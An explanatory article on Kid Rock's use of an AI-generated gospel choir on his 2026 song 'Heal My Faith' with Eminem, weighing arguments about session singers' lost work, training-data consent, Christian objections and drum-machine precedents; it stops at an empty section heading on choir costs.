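# Kid Rock's AI-generated choir on "Heal My Faith" with Eminem

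## The song, the AI choir and what Kid Rock said about it

"Heal My Faith" is a 2026 song by the American musician Kid Rock, with a guest verse by the rapper Eminem. It comes from *Halfway 2 Jesus*, a Christian album that Kid Rock released on 17 October 2026. On the 30 October episode of the American talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, he said he had generated the song's gospel choir with artificial intelligence instead of hiring singers. Maher objected that choir singers had lost work, and several outlets reported the exchange in early November.

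Kid Rock has named Suno, a commercial music generator, as the source of choir and orchestral passages on the album. Music generators are AI systems that turn a text prompt, lyrics or a reference recording into finished audio. An AI choir consists of choir vocals generated by such a system, with no singers recorded for the song.

Many people use these tools for more than backing vocals. Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) is a guest essay by a Suno user who kept lyrics in a notebook for three decades before hearing them as songs. Professionals reportedly use Suno too. The actor Jeff Bridges told the podcaster Theo Von that "all the guys in Nashville" now use it, according to *Jeff Bridges Introduces Theo Von to Making AI Music With Suno* (Kaloi, 2026). This is only Bridges's impression, but Kid Rock did find most of the musicians for this album in Nashville.

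### The album and the late change of songs

Kid Rock, whose real name is Robert James Ritchie, is 55 and made his name in Detroit. He began as a rapper, lost his first major-label deal and moved gradually towards rock before *Devil Without a Cause* (1998) was certified diamond in the US for ten million copies. He has been friends with Eminem since 1990. *Eminem and Kid Rock's Relationship, Explained* (Sanfiorenzo, 2026) describes how Eminem, then unknown, challenged him to a rap battle at a record-shop appearance and left with advice to slow down and enunciate. Later, while each was finishing the album that made him famous, Kid Rock added scratches to Eminem's "My Fault" and Eminem rapped on Kid Rock's "Fuck Off". They have recorded little together since. Kid Rock is one of Donald Trump's best-known supporters in music, and Eminem is one of his best-known critics.

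*Halfway 2 Jesus* has 17 songs and a parental advisory sticker. Kid Rock said he had wanted to write the songs he would like to hear in church, and that he hopes to take them into arenas and stadiums for Saturday-night revivals with beer (Kamman, 2026, *Kid Rock hopes Christian album featuring Eminem will bring revival*). A big gospel choir is an obvious choice for a record with that ambition.

The track list Kid Rock posted on 1 October listed Eminem on "7 Sins". On 14 October, Kid Rock announced in a video on X that Lil Wayne had taken over that song and that Eminem would appear on "Heal My Faith" instead (Martinez, 2026, *Kid Rock Moves Eminem Collab From "7 Sins" to "Heal My Faith"*). Two days after the album came out, Kamman still had Eminem on "7 Sins".

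Kid Rock told *Billboard* that the switch was Eminem's idea. The News International's *Kid Rock makes surprising confession about Eminem ahead of his album* (2026) quotes the interview at length; the "confession" is about their friendship, not AI. By Kid Rock's account, Eminem saw the track list and asked when Kid Rock had last listened to the first song they had worked on. Eminem then listened to it himself and proposed that they swap. He sent back a new verse about their shared history, including their time living at the same apartments and Kid Rock's encouragement at an early Eminem show.

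In the 14 October video, Kid Rock also praised the people behind the record. He said the guests, musicians, songwriters and engineers came from different backgrounds and held different politics but had still managed to make something together.

The song reached No. 38 on *Billboard*'s Hot Christian Songs chart but missed the Hot 100, the magazine's main American singles chart for all genres, according to IBTimes UK's *Eminem Called 'Spineless' Over MAGA Star Kid Rock Collaboration*. That is a weak showing for two artists this famous, but no evidence links it to the AI choir.

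### From *Billboard* to Bill Maher

By 16 October, the day before the album's release, Kid Rock had told *Billboard* that he had used Suno to create choir and orchestral passages and had recorded most of the album with Nashville musicians. IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026) led with this disclosure and his defence of the software as "another tool". At that stage, he said that Suno had helped him realise his ideas but had not written the songs.

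Hardly any outlets seem to have reported this. Others focused on the story of Eminem's verse, which came from the same interview. The News International used the interview to cover the friendship and the switch of songs. Chelosky (2026), in *Eminem Defends New Kid Rock Collaboration*, quoted from it on how the two men handle their political differences. Neither article mentions Suno. A fan who followed the release through the Eminem coverage could easily have reached the end of October without learning that the album used AI.

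Kid Rock and Maher discussed AI on Maher's show on 30 October. *Kid Rock Admits He Used AI on New Eminem Collaboration* (Galiher, 2026), a Vice article, gives the fullest account and links to a clip of the exchange on X. Maher said that AI could now produce a Kid Rock song "almost indistinguishable" from a real one. Kid Rock was somewhat hesitant about the technology, but said he had used it for the choir vocals on "Heal My Faith" by prompting it for a Southern Gospel choir. When Maher raised the singers' lost work, Kid Rock drew a comparison to the drum machine. He also said that he saw the dangers of AI, which he called "a tool right now", and wanted it "regulated at the highest levels".

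The first coverage of the episode focused on a dispute over Maher's condition at a White House dinner with Trump, which *Kid Rock Accuses Bill Maher of Being 'High' During WH Dinner* (Leeman, 2026) reported on 31 October. Coverage of the AI choir began on 2 November and presented Kid Rock's remarks as a confession. *Kid Rock Fesses Up To Using AI In Song With Eminem* (Anderson, 2026) appeared first, and Galiher used "admits" a few hours later. IBTimes UK published *Kid Rock Confirms Using AI Choir In Eminem Track* (2026) the next day.

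"Confirms" is the fairest of these verbs, because Kid Rock was not admitting to something he had hidden. Two weeks earlier, he had told *Billboard* that AI made some of the choir passages on the 17-song album, and he had defended it. Readers of that interview would not necessarily have known which songs he meant. On 30 October he added that "Heal My Faith", the song with Eminem, was one of them, which was news to people who had been listening to it since 17 October.

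AI generated the sound of a choir for "Heal My Faith". Anderson reported that it produced the song's "chorus", which can mean either a refrain or a choir, but the other accounts point to a choir. Galiher and IBTimes UK both reported choir vocals, Kid Rock spoke of "getting a choir", and Maher replied by talking about the many people in one. The choir may well sing during the refrain, which would help explain the confusion, but there is no report that AI wrote the refrain or sang the lead, and Kid Rock had told *Billboard* that Suno did not write his songs.

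The system that made the choir on "Heal My Faith" is also unconfirmed. Kid Rock named Suno when he talked to *Billboard* about the album as a whole, but in the reported exchange with Maher he talked about AI and prompting without naming a product. Suno is by far the most likely candidate, but no report connects it by name to this choir, and an artist can use more than one tool on a 17-song record.

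### Why he did not hire a choir

Kid Rock's reasons for using an AI choir have been reported in fragments, and the best documented is impatience. Galiher quotes him telling Maher, "I'm an impatient guy," and adding that everything he looks at in life now is time, and how much of it he has. He also said, "It's not about the money of getting a choir." The headline of Anderson's article quotes a similar remark, "If I can save time...".

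According to the summary of the 3 November article by IBTimes UK, Kid Rock used AI because the singers he wanted were unavailable and he wished to save time. Galiher quotes him at greater length but does not mention unavailable singers. The claim about singers may be a fair paraphrase of something Kid Rock said on air, but so far it rests on one outlet's wording, so it deserves less confidence than the remarks about time.

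Both reasons can be true. If the singers Kid Rock had in mind were busy, he could have waited for them, looked for others or done without, but he may have been impatient enough to use a music generator instead. It is less clear whether he tried to book particular singers and turned to AI when he couldn't get them, or was simply impatient and may never have contacted anyone. His quoted words are compatible with either account. The difference matters for Maher's complaint, because if Kid Rock tried to book singers who were unavailable, they could not have taken the job anyway, although Nashville has many other singers who could have.

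The release schedule offers some support for time pressure as a reason for using an AI choir. Kid Rock told *Billboard* that there had been a lot of stress over the album and compared it with the last-minute work on his 1998 breakthrough. "Heal My Faith" was part of the late rush. The track list of 1 October still had Eminem on another song, and the album came out sixteen days later. Recording a real choir involves writing or arranging the parts, finding singers, agreeing on a date and a studio, rehearsing and mixing, which is a lot to do in about two weeks.

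This deserves limited weight because nobody has reported when Kid Rock made the choir. He said "Heal My Faith" was an older song that he and Eminem had started and set aside, so the choir could have been on it long before Eminem proposed the switch. He also talked to Maher about the time he has left, not about a deadline, and that reason would apply equally to his next album or to one with no release date.

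The only evidence about money is Kid Rock's own statement. It is believable, since a man with a diamond album can presumably pay for a choir, and a choir costs little compared with recording 17 songs with hired musicians. But time and money are hard to separate in a recording studio, where people charge by the session and delays add to the bill. His statement is best read as a claim about his motive, not about how much he saved.

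His explanations in the two interviews also addressed different worries. He defended himself to *Billboard* against the suspicion that a machine had written his music, and explained to Maher why he had not called a choir. Even if he is the sole author of every song on the record, he could still have used AI in place of singers.

### The reaction, and the larger quarrel over Eminem

"Heal My Faith" was already controversial for political reasons when the AI choir became news. The controversy began with the track list. Lavin (2026), in *Eminem Fans Think Kid Rock Feature Announcement Is Fake*, reported that on 1 October many Eminem fans refused to believe he was on the album at all, and some guessed that Kid Rock had reused an old verse. Others brought up Eminem's 2017 performance at the BET Hip Hop Awards, in which he attacked Trump and told fans who supported Trump to choose between the two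 men. Once the song was out, critics called Eminem "spineless". Galbraith (2026), in *Eminem's Kid Rock collab shows the risk of cozying up to MAGA*, argued on 21 October that Eminem might lose more goodwill over the association than the pop singer Tate McRae had lost over a duet with the country star Morgan Wallen.

All of that criticism was about Eminem's choice of partner, and it came before the Maher episode, except perhaps for some of the later "spineless" remarks. It shouldn't be counted as a backlash against the AI choir, nor should the chart result be attributed to such a backlash.

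The choir itself has drawn much less reaction. Its sharpest critic on record is Maher, who criticized it to Kid Rock in person moments after hearing about it. The headlines use the language of admission, which implies that using AI was something to be ashamed of, but the articles mostly relay the conversation. Galiher expected the news to give the talk about the song "new life".

Eminem does not appear to have commented on the choir, and the coverage shows no comment from the album's producers or any choir singer. His one public statement about the collaboration is a post from release day, 17 October, which Chelosky quoted. Responding to political criticism, he wrote that it was "not about choosing sides" and that he was making music with an old friend. The post came a day after the reports of Suno on the album, but thirteen days before Kid Rock tied AI to this song, so it cannot count as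 an endorsement of the choir. Kid Rock has said that Eminem listened to the song, asked to switch and sent his part back, but he has not said whether the choir was already there when Eminem heard it, or whether Eminem knew where it came from.

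## The arguments for and against an AI choir

Kid Rock had been defending AI in music for almost a year when Maher challenged him about the choir. In November 2025 Core Memory, a YouTube channel about science and technology, tried to make a believable country song with AI and asked him to judge it. He called the result "average" and, according to MetalSucks' *Kid Rock’s on the Wrong Side of History Again*, told the hosts they "might want to stick in the tech lane". He liked the technology better than the song, and in that video he made most of the arguments for AI that he has used since.

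### A nail gun and a drum machine

Kid Rock's main comparison was between AI and a nail gun. "You can pound in a nail with a rock if you want," he said. *Kid Rock doesn’t mind if you generate an AI song* (Baldin, 2025) also quotes him calling AI "another tool", a phrase he used again with *Billboard* in October 2026. He saw no point in fighting something that nobody could stop.

Kid Rock's claim to *Billboard* that Suno realised his ideas without writing the songs is persuasive. A songwriter who wants a gospel choir has always needed someone else to supply the sound. If he had hired twenty singers, nobody would have said that they wrote "Heal My Faith", and there is no better case for crediting the song to software. *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (RealClearBooks, 2026), an essay by a Nashville songwriter, gives some support to the distinction between writing a song and producing it. At a meeting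 where amateurs played their songs to a music publisher, the songwriter heard a Suno track that was "a great recording of a bad song", followed by one after another with superb playing and singing but weak words and tunes.

The nail gun is a poor comparison for the choir, though. A nail gun speeds up the work of a carpenter who would otherwise use a hammer, but Kid Rock was never going to sing all the parts of a gospel choir himself. That was a job for singers, and AI did not help them do it faster. A nail gun and a machine that puts up the whole frame both save time for someone buying a house, but a carpenter would see a big difference between them.

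Kid Rock made a better argument when he asked Maher, "Did we put drummers out of work when the drum machine was invented?" A drum machine does take the place of a player, and few listeners today think less of a record for using one. If drummers kept finding work after the drum machine arrived, perhaps choirs will keep finding work alongside AI.

But a person who programs a drum machine decides where each beat falls. A request for a Southern Gospel choir leaves far more to the music generator, including the harmonies, the phrasing and the point where the voices swell. Patient users can steer it. Jeff Kaiser, an amateur lyricist who cannot play an instrument, writes in Hypebot's essay that "Suno isn't hard to use — it's hard to aim." He first asked for little more than a slow country song with a male singer, and two of his early songs took dozens of attempts. His later prompts specify a "weathered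 country baritone", brushed percussion and no organ.

This is roughly the control a producer has over hired musicians, who perform while the producer describes a sound, rejects a take and asks for another. Galiher reports that Kid Rock told Maher how he had prompted his choir but does not repeat the details, so it is unclear whether he kept the first result or kept refining it. Kid Rock did not push the drum machine comparison very far, and soon after making it he said, "I know AI is something different."

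### How Nashville musicians use Suno

In July 2026, the country singer Joe Nichols described how people around him use Suno. According to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*, three songwriters wrote his single "Say La V" without AI, then had Suno produce the demo, a recording used to pitch a song to performers. Nichols turned the song down as "too pop" but kept humming it and eventually recorded a more country version. He also runs his own songs through Suno to see whether something he hears as bluesy gospel comes back as bluegrass.

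He goes no further than that. "I don't want it building anything for me," he said. He doesn't use Suno's singers because he thinks they are amazing, like "the best singers in the world combined as one singer", and that no human singer could match the result.

The songwriter in RealClearBooks went further than Nichols, uploading a rough demo and asking Suno for a "dark, soulful indie country cover". The results varied wildly, and one version sounded like a hit until hideous drums came in during the second verse. After many attempts, the songwriter kept two versions, downloaded them as stems (separate recordings of each part) and combined the best of both. Suno had added a minor chord in the bridge, mandolin parts, a final chorus an octave higher and a new idea for the background vocals. Not long ago, a recording that polished would have cost thousands of dollars and taken a couple of days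 with a producer and session musicians, while the Suno subscription cost $15. The songwriter then muted the AI singer and sang the lead over the AI band.

This is the best case for Suno as a tool, because the songwriter says exactly what it contributed and is honest about who it might harm. The same essay describes a touring guitarist who received an AI guitar part from a client as a reference. He doubted he could match it and thought perhaps five people alive could play that well. The songwriter also describes afternoons spent recording with Justin, a friend and one of the city's best guitarists, whose ideas always improve the songs. The songwriter calls AI that replaces this kind of collaboration "a net loss in my mind", but sees a gain when AI improves work that a person would otherwise have done alone.

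By that standard, how to judge the AI choir on "Heal My Faith" depends on what Kid Rock would have done without it. If he would have left the choir out, he resembles the songwriter at home with a laptop, but if he would have hired one, the AI choir was a net loss. He says money was not the reason he used AI, which counts against him.

Nichols and the songwriter used Suno mainly for demos, while Kid Rock put its output on a finished album. That difference is smaller than it looks, because session musicians also earn money from demos. All three kept AI away from the skill they most value in themselves, though they may have good reasons. Nichols, a singer, avoids Suno's vocals. The songwriter, considered a good singer even in Nashville, kept the AI band and replaced the AI voice. Kid Rock, who is proud of his songs, stresses that AI did not write them, and no choir singer had a say in where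 he used it.

Nichols told an interviewer that he didn't see much difference between Suno and Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch, since Auto-Tune also saves time. Saving Country Music objects that Auto-Tune needs a performance to correct, whereas Suno can create an entire one in seconds. The site also sees Auto-Tune as a warning, because producers first used it to fix one or two flat notes in a fine take, and some performers who can't sing later built careers on it. Kid Rock also used the AI choir to save time, and people rarely limit a tool that saves time and works well to emergencies.

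### "We put them all out of work"

Maher objected that a choir has a lot of people in it and "we put them all out of work". Kid Rock questioned that, and Maher answered that when the Beatles used a choir, they had to go and get one.

The Beatles comparison is better than it may sound. The Beatles had to hire singers to get a big choral sound, so a roomful of unknown people earned a day's pay. Maher was not saying that the band was kinder to singers or had higher standards. With a music generator, a star can get the same sound without paying any singers. Replacing a choir also affects more people than most uses of machines in a studio, since a choir can easily have twenty members and a drum machine replaces one player.

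Maher overstated his case. Producers could avoid hiring a choir long before Suno existed, for instance by using a sampled choir, which is software that plays back recordings of singers hired to make it. Losing one session also doesn't put a choir out of work, since the singers lose at most one booking.

Kid Rock had given a fuller answer to this objection a year earlier, when he told Core Memory that "industries are going to lose some workers" but "they'll come back in other spaces somewhere", as they always had. He may be right about the workforce as a whole, but a gospel singer who loses session fees could still spend years looking for other work, and it may have nothing to do with singing. Baldin points out that Kid Rock's view is privileged, since he had his great success before sales of physical records collapsed.

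SAG-AFTRA, the American union that represents actors and recording singers, agrees with parts of both men's arguments. In a union statement, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AI tools both "an existential threat to our livelihood and art" and an opportunity to "augment and amplify what we do". The union has concentrated on consent and pay. In April 2024 it announced a deal on sound recordings with Warner, Sony, Universal and Disney, which its members then overwhelmingly approved.

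Much of that deal concerns digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular performer's voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) sets out the terms. A company generally needs the singer's consent for each project and must describe the intended use in reasonable detail. It must give at least 48 hours' notice of a session to make the replica and pay for that session as work. If the replica appears on a released track, a session singer (someone hired for a recording who is not the featured artist) is paid for at least three "sides" per project. A side is the union's unit of payment, roughly one song.

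These rules would help a singer whose voice a label had copied. They are of little use against a choir that a music generator makes from a general description. Such a choir need not resemble anyone in particular, so there is no obvious person to ask for permission or to pay.

Another part of the deal is closer to Kid Rock's case. Labels must make payments when AI-generated tracks with synthetic vocals earn streaming money, and must notify the union and bargain over terms when they license such tracks, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*. It is unclear whether these rules would cover a song in which an AI choir backs two human stars, and they bind only companies that signed the deal.

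Maher thinks Kid Rock should have hired a choir, while SAG-AFTRA accepts in its contract that labels will sometimes release synthetic singing and tries to make them pay for it. The contract expires on 31 December 2026, so the union will soon be able to ask for more.

When the deal was announced, Crabtree-Ireland said that music must be "rooted in genuine human expression and experience". Verdict, a business news site, quoted him alongside Josep Bori, a research director at the analytics firm GlobalData, who expected that software could entirely replace background actors and extras in films. Choir singers are in a similar position to extras, because the audience notices that there are many of them but doesn't know their names, and so may not notice if software replaces them.

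### Singers who never gave permission

Singers who would never have worked for Kid Rock may still object to his AI choir, because a music generator can imitate a choir only by learning from recordings of people singing. Record labels have sued the music generator company Suno, alleging that it copied their recordings without permission. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025), an NPR essay about the hip-hop producer's work with Suno, notes that the company does not dispute this. Suno argues that the copying was fair use, an American rule that allows some unauthorized copying of protected works.

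The main difference between an AI choir and a sampled one is that the singers in a sampled choir went to a studio knowing what the recordings were for, and somebody paid them. People whose recordings were used to train a music generator may not even know it.

Musicians have protested against this. The Artist Rights Alliance, an American musicians' group, called the unchecked use of AI an "assault on human creativity" in a 2024 open letter. In February 2025 more than 1,000 British artists released a silent album, *Is This What We Want?*, to oppose copyright changes that would make it easier for AI companies to train on their work. Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) describes the album and includes the argument that a model trained on Elton John and the Beatles will produce music like theirs, which it could not do without their recordings. On 3 June 2026 a plane towed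 a "Say No to Suno" banner over a meeting of investors and technology executives in California. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* suggests "Stealing Music Is Bad Karma" as possible wording for a second banner.

The complaint does not come only from people who dislike Kid Rock's politics. Fox News, whose audience surely includes many of his fans, ran two radio programmes about it in September 2026. Fox News Radio's *Is AI Destroying Music?* (2026) introduced a country star's warning by saying that AI songs borrow from real artists without permission. Fox News Radio's *Country Star John Rich on AI* (2026) covered musicians' fears for their livelihoods. The songwriter in RealClearBooks connects the two worries, calling it a "cruel irony" that musicians "may be replaced by AI trained on their own work".

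Vernon Reid, the guitarist of the rock band Living Colour, raised a deeper objection when a *Rolling Stone* writer sent him a Mississippi Delta blues song made with Suno. He spoke of an old dystopian ideal of separating "despised humanity from its creative output". He meant that the blues came out of what he called "historical human drama", and that a machine could now produce the sound without the people who had lived through it. Black gospel grew out of much of the same history, though Reid was not talking about Kid Rock. Paying the singers in the training data would not resolve Reid's objection.

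A common reply is that human musicians also learn by copying. Chad Nelson, the creative director at OpenAI, has said that very few people are true originators and that "a lot of what we create is derivative". The NPR essay accepts that much work is derivative but argues that people learn and grow in ways that models can't. The practical effects also differ, because a person who learns gospel by imitating old records adds one singer to those who need work, while a music generator trained on the same records can supply vocals for any number of albums at once.

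Kid Rock's more personal reply is that he is happy for people to do the same to him. If a hundred thousand people wanted to write songs with his intellectual property or his voice, he told Core Memory, "go for it". He hoped somebody would "nail one" and promised that person a piece of it. He expected his political opponents to make him sing obscene lyrics and said he would laugh at those too.

That is generous, and it clears him of hypocrisy. But he also explained that he would get to sing the song live, and "we make the majority of our money live at the gate". A good imitation of Kid Rock helps sell tickets to his shows, but an anonymous alto in a gospel choir gains nothing from being imitated, because her name isn't on the ticket and the session fee was all her pay. Kid Rock was also consenting only to the use of his own voice, and he can't consent on her behalf.

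Some musicians have used AI without raising this problem. The composer Holly Herndon, whom the NPR essay treats as one of the more thoughtful artists in the field, trained a model on her own voice and used it to explore new vocal techniques. Someone could similarly make an AI choir with singers who agreed to it and were paid. That would answer the complaint about consent, but Maher would still want to know why nobody had booked a choir for the song.

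### Costly worship

"Heal My Faith" is also a religious song, and some Christians object to AI in sacred music for reasons unrelated to pay or permission. They argued publicly about this in November 2025, eleven months before the song came out, over Solomon Ray, an AI soul singer created by the conservative hip-hop artist Christopher "Topher" Townsend. Ray's album *Faithful Soul* reached the top of the iTunes Christian and gospel chart. *Christian hip-hop artist responds to Forrest Frank's criticism of AI singer* (Foley, 2025) lists four of Ray's songs in the iTunes top 40 for the same category.

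The Christian singer Forrest Frank objected that "AI does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it". He was concerned for listeners, and found it "really weird to be opening up your spirit to something that has no spirit".

A man actually named Solomon Ray was more concerned about the people making the music. He leads worship at a Montana church and has worked as a session musician for several well-known Christian artists. Friends began texting him about his sudden success. Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025) quotes him asking, "How much of your heart are you pouring into this?" He said the answer is zero if AI generates the music, and that "God wants costly worship."

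If worship should require sacrifice, then the weeks it takes to find and rehearse a choir are part of the offering. That standard is uncomfortable for Kid Rock, who used AI to save time. He could answer that he is a rock star making an album and not a worship leader, but he also wants to hold revivals with these songs.

The hip-hop artist Derek Minor defended AI gospel against Frank. He pointed out that non-Christians had helped write much-loved Christian songs and had played guitar, bass or drums on others. In WORD FM's *Derek Minor Defends AI Christian Topping Artist Amid Forrest Frank's Concerns*, he asks what would happen if an atheist had made the loop that a Christian producer built a song on. He also asks, "What if the person that's using the AI is a Christian?" Such a person might have taste and a wish to worship but no talent for writing or performing. Minor advised judging artists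 "by their fruit". Townsend similarly described Ray's music as "inspired by a Christian", even if a Christian did not perform it.

Minor's argument works well against the idea that everyone on a Christian record has to believe. A hired Nashville choir could include people who don't, and nobody checks a session singer's faith. The argument works less well against the human Ray, who was asking what the maker puts into the music. But his answer of zero would be unfair if applied to "Heal My Faith". According to Christianity Today, AI created the other Solomon Ray's persona, voice, performance style and lyrics. On "Heal My Faith", only the choir lacks a human performer. Kid Rock and Eminem both perform, and Eminem wrote his verse.

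The choir is an awkward part to leave to AI, however. In a gospel song it often sounds like a congregation answering the soloist, which suggests that others share the soloist's faith, but the choir on "Heal My Faith" has no human singers to share it. Singing in a choir is also one of the most sociable ways to make music, and Christianity Today says that artists and others in Christian music value the community involved in making it. The magazine cites Todd Korpi, who wrote *AI Goes to Church* and fears that AI will feed a growing preference for "the convenience of disembodied interaction".

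Churches have argued about technology in music before. The Churches of Christ historically objected to instruments in congregational singing, and modern churches have had to decide what to do about pitch correction and click tracks, which keep a band in time. The historian Leah Payne says contemporary Christian music has always been "part business, part devotional activity, part religious instruction". Someone who mainly cares about getting the message across has little reason to reject an AI choir, but there is a good reason to reject one if singing is itself an act of worship.

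Other Christian artists took positions in between. Phil Wickham, for whom the human Ray has worked, wrote that AI should at most be "a tool for humans, not a replacement for them". Colton Dixon thought it could speed up a long and tedious process, but could also become a crutch for people who should be seeking inspiration from the Holy Spirit. Kid Rock could cite Dixon's point about speed in his own defence, but would have more trouble with Wickham's comment because the choir, although a tool for him, replaced human singers.

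Minor also qualified his defence, writing that he was not telling people to support AI "built off the backs of artists without their consent". He could therefore approve of an AI choir in principle and still object to one made with Suno.

### Why Kid Rock also wants regulation

Kid Rock called for regulation "at the highest levels" shortly after defending his choir. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a person can use something the law allows and still want a stricter law. He already does this with concert tickets, which he sells in an industry he wants the government to regulate. According to Baldin, he has worked with the Trump administration on ticketing rules and has proposed technology to verify online buyers' identities.

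In Galiher's account, Kid Rock told Maher that he sees the dangers of AI but did not list them, propose a rule or say who should enforce one. He is more specific about tickets, where he can name the problem, bots that buy them up for resale, and a remedy. He called AI "a tool right now", which suggests that he worries more about what it might become than about choir vocals.

Kid Rock's earlier remarks are slightly more specific. On Theo Von's podcast in March 2024, he supported new Tennessee legislation to protect artists from AI that exploits their voice or likeness, according to Shortform's episode summary, *E491 Kid Rock*. In the Core Memory video, he said that he had "a special place in my heart" for songwriters and that there might have to be "some legislation" for them, and "maybe for artists too", but that people shouldn't be "unreasonable about something we can't stop". MetalSucks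 mocked the idea that his friend Trump would help, saying Trump had led the way in removing restrictions on the AI industry.

These remarks suggest he would support laws that protect songwriters and recognisable performers but keep the tools available. Such laws would be consistent with his offer to let others use his voice, because artists could still give permission. They would also allow his choir, as long as nobody could recognise a particular singer in it. But a law requiring permission for training data could have made Suno more expensive or kept him from using it. He has not said whether he would support one.

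Kid Rock and Maher left out much of what someone writing rules for AI choirs would need to know. They disagreed about lost work, but neither offered any evidence on whether machines have left drummers and singers with fewer jobs. They did not discuss the source of the voices, which depends on what the music generator was trained on and on what terms. They also did not discuss disclosure or ownership. The human Solomon Ray recognised his AI namesake as a machine at once but thinks most listeners would not, and Nichols says that artists who deny using Suno are "lying through their teeth". Timbaland asked *Rolling Stone* not to print his Suno prompts because he feared he might not be able to copyright them. It is reasonable to ask whether anyone had to tell fans of "Heal My Faith" about the choir, and whether Kid Rock owns it.

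## Whether machines have put drummers and singers out of work

Drum machines took work from some session drummers in the 1980s, so the answer to Kid Rock's question to Maher is partly yes. It is much harder to say how many drummers lost work, or how much they lost, because the evidence is mostly musicians' memories and magazine articles, and hardly anyone seems to have counted bookings. Reliable counts are just as scarce for choir singers today, although union pay rates show how much money a singer loses with each lost session.

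### Session drummers and the LM-1

Studio drummers worried about the LM-1, which the American engineer Roger Linn released in 1980. According to the recording magazine Mix, it was the first programmable drum machine with realistic samples, or short digital recordings, of real drums. It had 18 sounds but no cymbals, because a long crash took up too much memory. It cost $4,995, roughly $20,000 in 2026 money, and Linn sold only about 500.

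Even the few LM-1s sold could have hurt studio drummers, because the buyers, according to Mix, were seemingly all producers and composers who had previously hired session players. If 500 machines each replaced one session a week, drummers would have lost 26,000 sessions a year. That figure is only an illustration. Mix gives no count of lost sessions, but it says the LM-1 put studio drummers on the "endangered species list". In 1982 Linn replaced the LM-1 with the LinnDrum, which had cymbals and cost $3,000.

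Mix also says that jobs suddenly appeared for people who could program the machines. Some drummers took them, including Jeff Porcaro of the band Toto, a leading session player who bought his own LM-1 and offered programming as a service. This is good evidence for Kid Rock's view that displaced workers find a place elsewhere, since a drummer knows better than most people what a drum machine should play. But it helped that Porcaro had his reputation and several thousand dollars to spend.

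Hal Blaine, who played on "I Got You Babe" and "Can't Help Falling in Love", fared worse. In a Los Angeles Times (2003) profile, he recalled that his phone never stopped ringing in the 1960s and early 1970s, then went silent over the following decade. "I'd be homeless today without my pension," he said. According to the profile, he lost work because of both the drum machine and changing musical taste, and much of his lost wealth was due to a bitter divorce. He was also about 51 when the LM-1 came out. His case shows that a star session drummer could lose nearly all his work, but it doesn't show how much of that loss was due to the machine. The profile also describes it as hyperbole to call the session drummer dead.

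Another Mix article describes the Los Angeles studios of the late 1970s as having plentiful work and generous budgets before technology changed the conditions. According to the article, the "first-call" players, the ones producers phone first, are still working, most of them a lot. That is encouraging, but these are the musicians most likely to survive a slump, and drummers who were less in demand may still have had to find other jobs.

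Together, these accounts make it very likely that drum machines took a good deal of studio work from drummers, and that programming work made up for some of the loss. None of them includes the figures that would settle the matter, such as the number of drum sessions per year before and after 1980.

Drummers also had some protection that choir singers lack. Bands still wanted a drummer on stage, and the drum machine created a new sound as well as replacing an old one. Reverb's *Roger Linn on Drum Samples, Prince, and Unlocking Virtuosity in Electronic Music* lists the Human League's "Don't You Want Me" among Linn's favourite uses of the LM-1. Such records were not necessarily lost bookings, because a band that wanted a machine's sound might never have called a session drummer. Kid Rock, however, wanted his AI choir to sound like a Southern Gospel choir, a sound that singers already provide.

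### The British vote against synthesizers

A 1982 dispute in Britain is closer to Maher's complaint because it was about large groups of players. The American singer Barry Manilow toured the UK that January with synthesizers imitating an orchestra. On 23 May, members of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* takes this account from a book by Dylan Jones, who says members were particularly worried about London's West End theatres, where they imagined orchestra pits full of "technicians".

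Sources disagree on whether the UK Musicians' Union ever banned synthesizers. Duxson (2022) writes in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that the motion came from a meeting of the union's Central London Branch, and that the union eventually lifted its ban. MusicRadar, citing a website on the union's history, says that a ban was never policy, although an executive committee passed a resolution for one later that year. The safest conclusion is that some members voted for a ban and that it did not last, if it ever took effect.

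The vote is evidence of what musicians feared, but it doesn't measure how many lost work. Manilow's tour is more concrete evidence, since it used several synthesizer players where his previous tour had an orchestra. Some musicians still got work playing the synthesizers, but a handful of keyboard players can cover for a whole string section.

When a producer replaced one drummer with one drum machine programmer, the number of jobs could stay the same. But Kid Rock replaced a whole choir and, by his own account, wrote the prompts himself instead of paying singers. IBTimes UK reported that he also used Suno for orchestral passages, which is what the London branch was worried about, though Nashville musicians played on most of the album.

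### Choirs made from recordings

The sampled choir would have been a closer precedent for Kid Rock, and the idea is older than the LM-1. The Mellotron, a keyboard that rock bands took up in the 1960s, played a strip of tape for each key, and its makers later offered tapes of a choir.

To make a modern sampled choir, a software company hires singers and records them on many notes, at several volumes and on different vowels. Some companies also record consonants and syllables so that the software can form words. A composer then plays the parts on a keyboard or writes them into a computer. The singers typically receive a fee for the original sessions and nothing more, however many people buy or use the software.

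The LM-1 worked in much the same way, since it contained recordings of a real drummer. Linn told Reverb that the drummer was Art Wood, a friend he had played with in bands, and complained that people kept crediting more famous drummers. One player can supply a whole drum machine because a drum hit is short and sounds much the same each time. A sung note changes with the pitch, the vowel and the word that follows, and a choir has many people singing at once, so a sampled choir takes far more recording. Even then, it is hard to reproduce the slides, shouts and slightly ragged timing of gospel.

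An AI choir can produce those details in one go, without anyone writing the parts. That makes it a bigger threat to gospel singers than a sampled choir, which was always better at long "aahs" behind a film trailer. Singers are also paid for at least one round of sessions to make a sampled choir, whereas nobody held a session for the AI choir on "Heal My Faith". The use of older recordings to train music generators raises a separate problem of consent.

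AI choirs and sampled choirs have the same effect on singers who aren't hired. A composer who uses a sampled choir on forty soundtracks may have avoided forty bookings, and only the singers who recorded the samples were paid. Producers have used sampled choirs for decades without having to defend the practice on television. If Maher objects to AI choirs only because of lost work, he should object to many sampled choirs too.

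### What twelve singers would have cost

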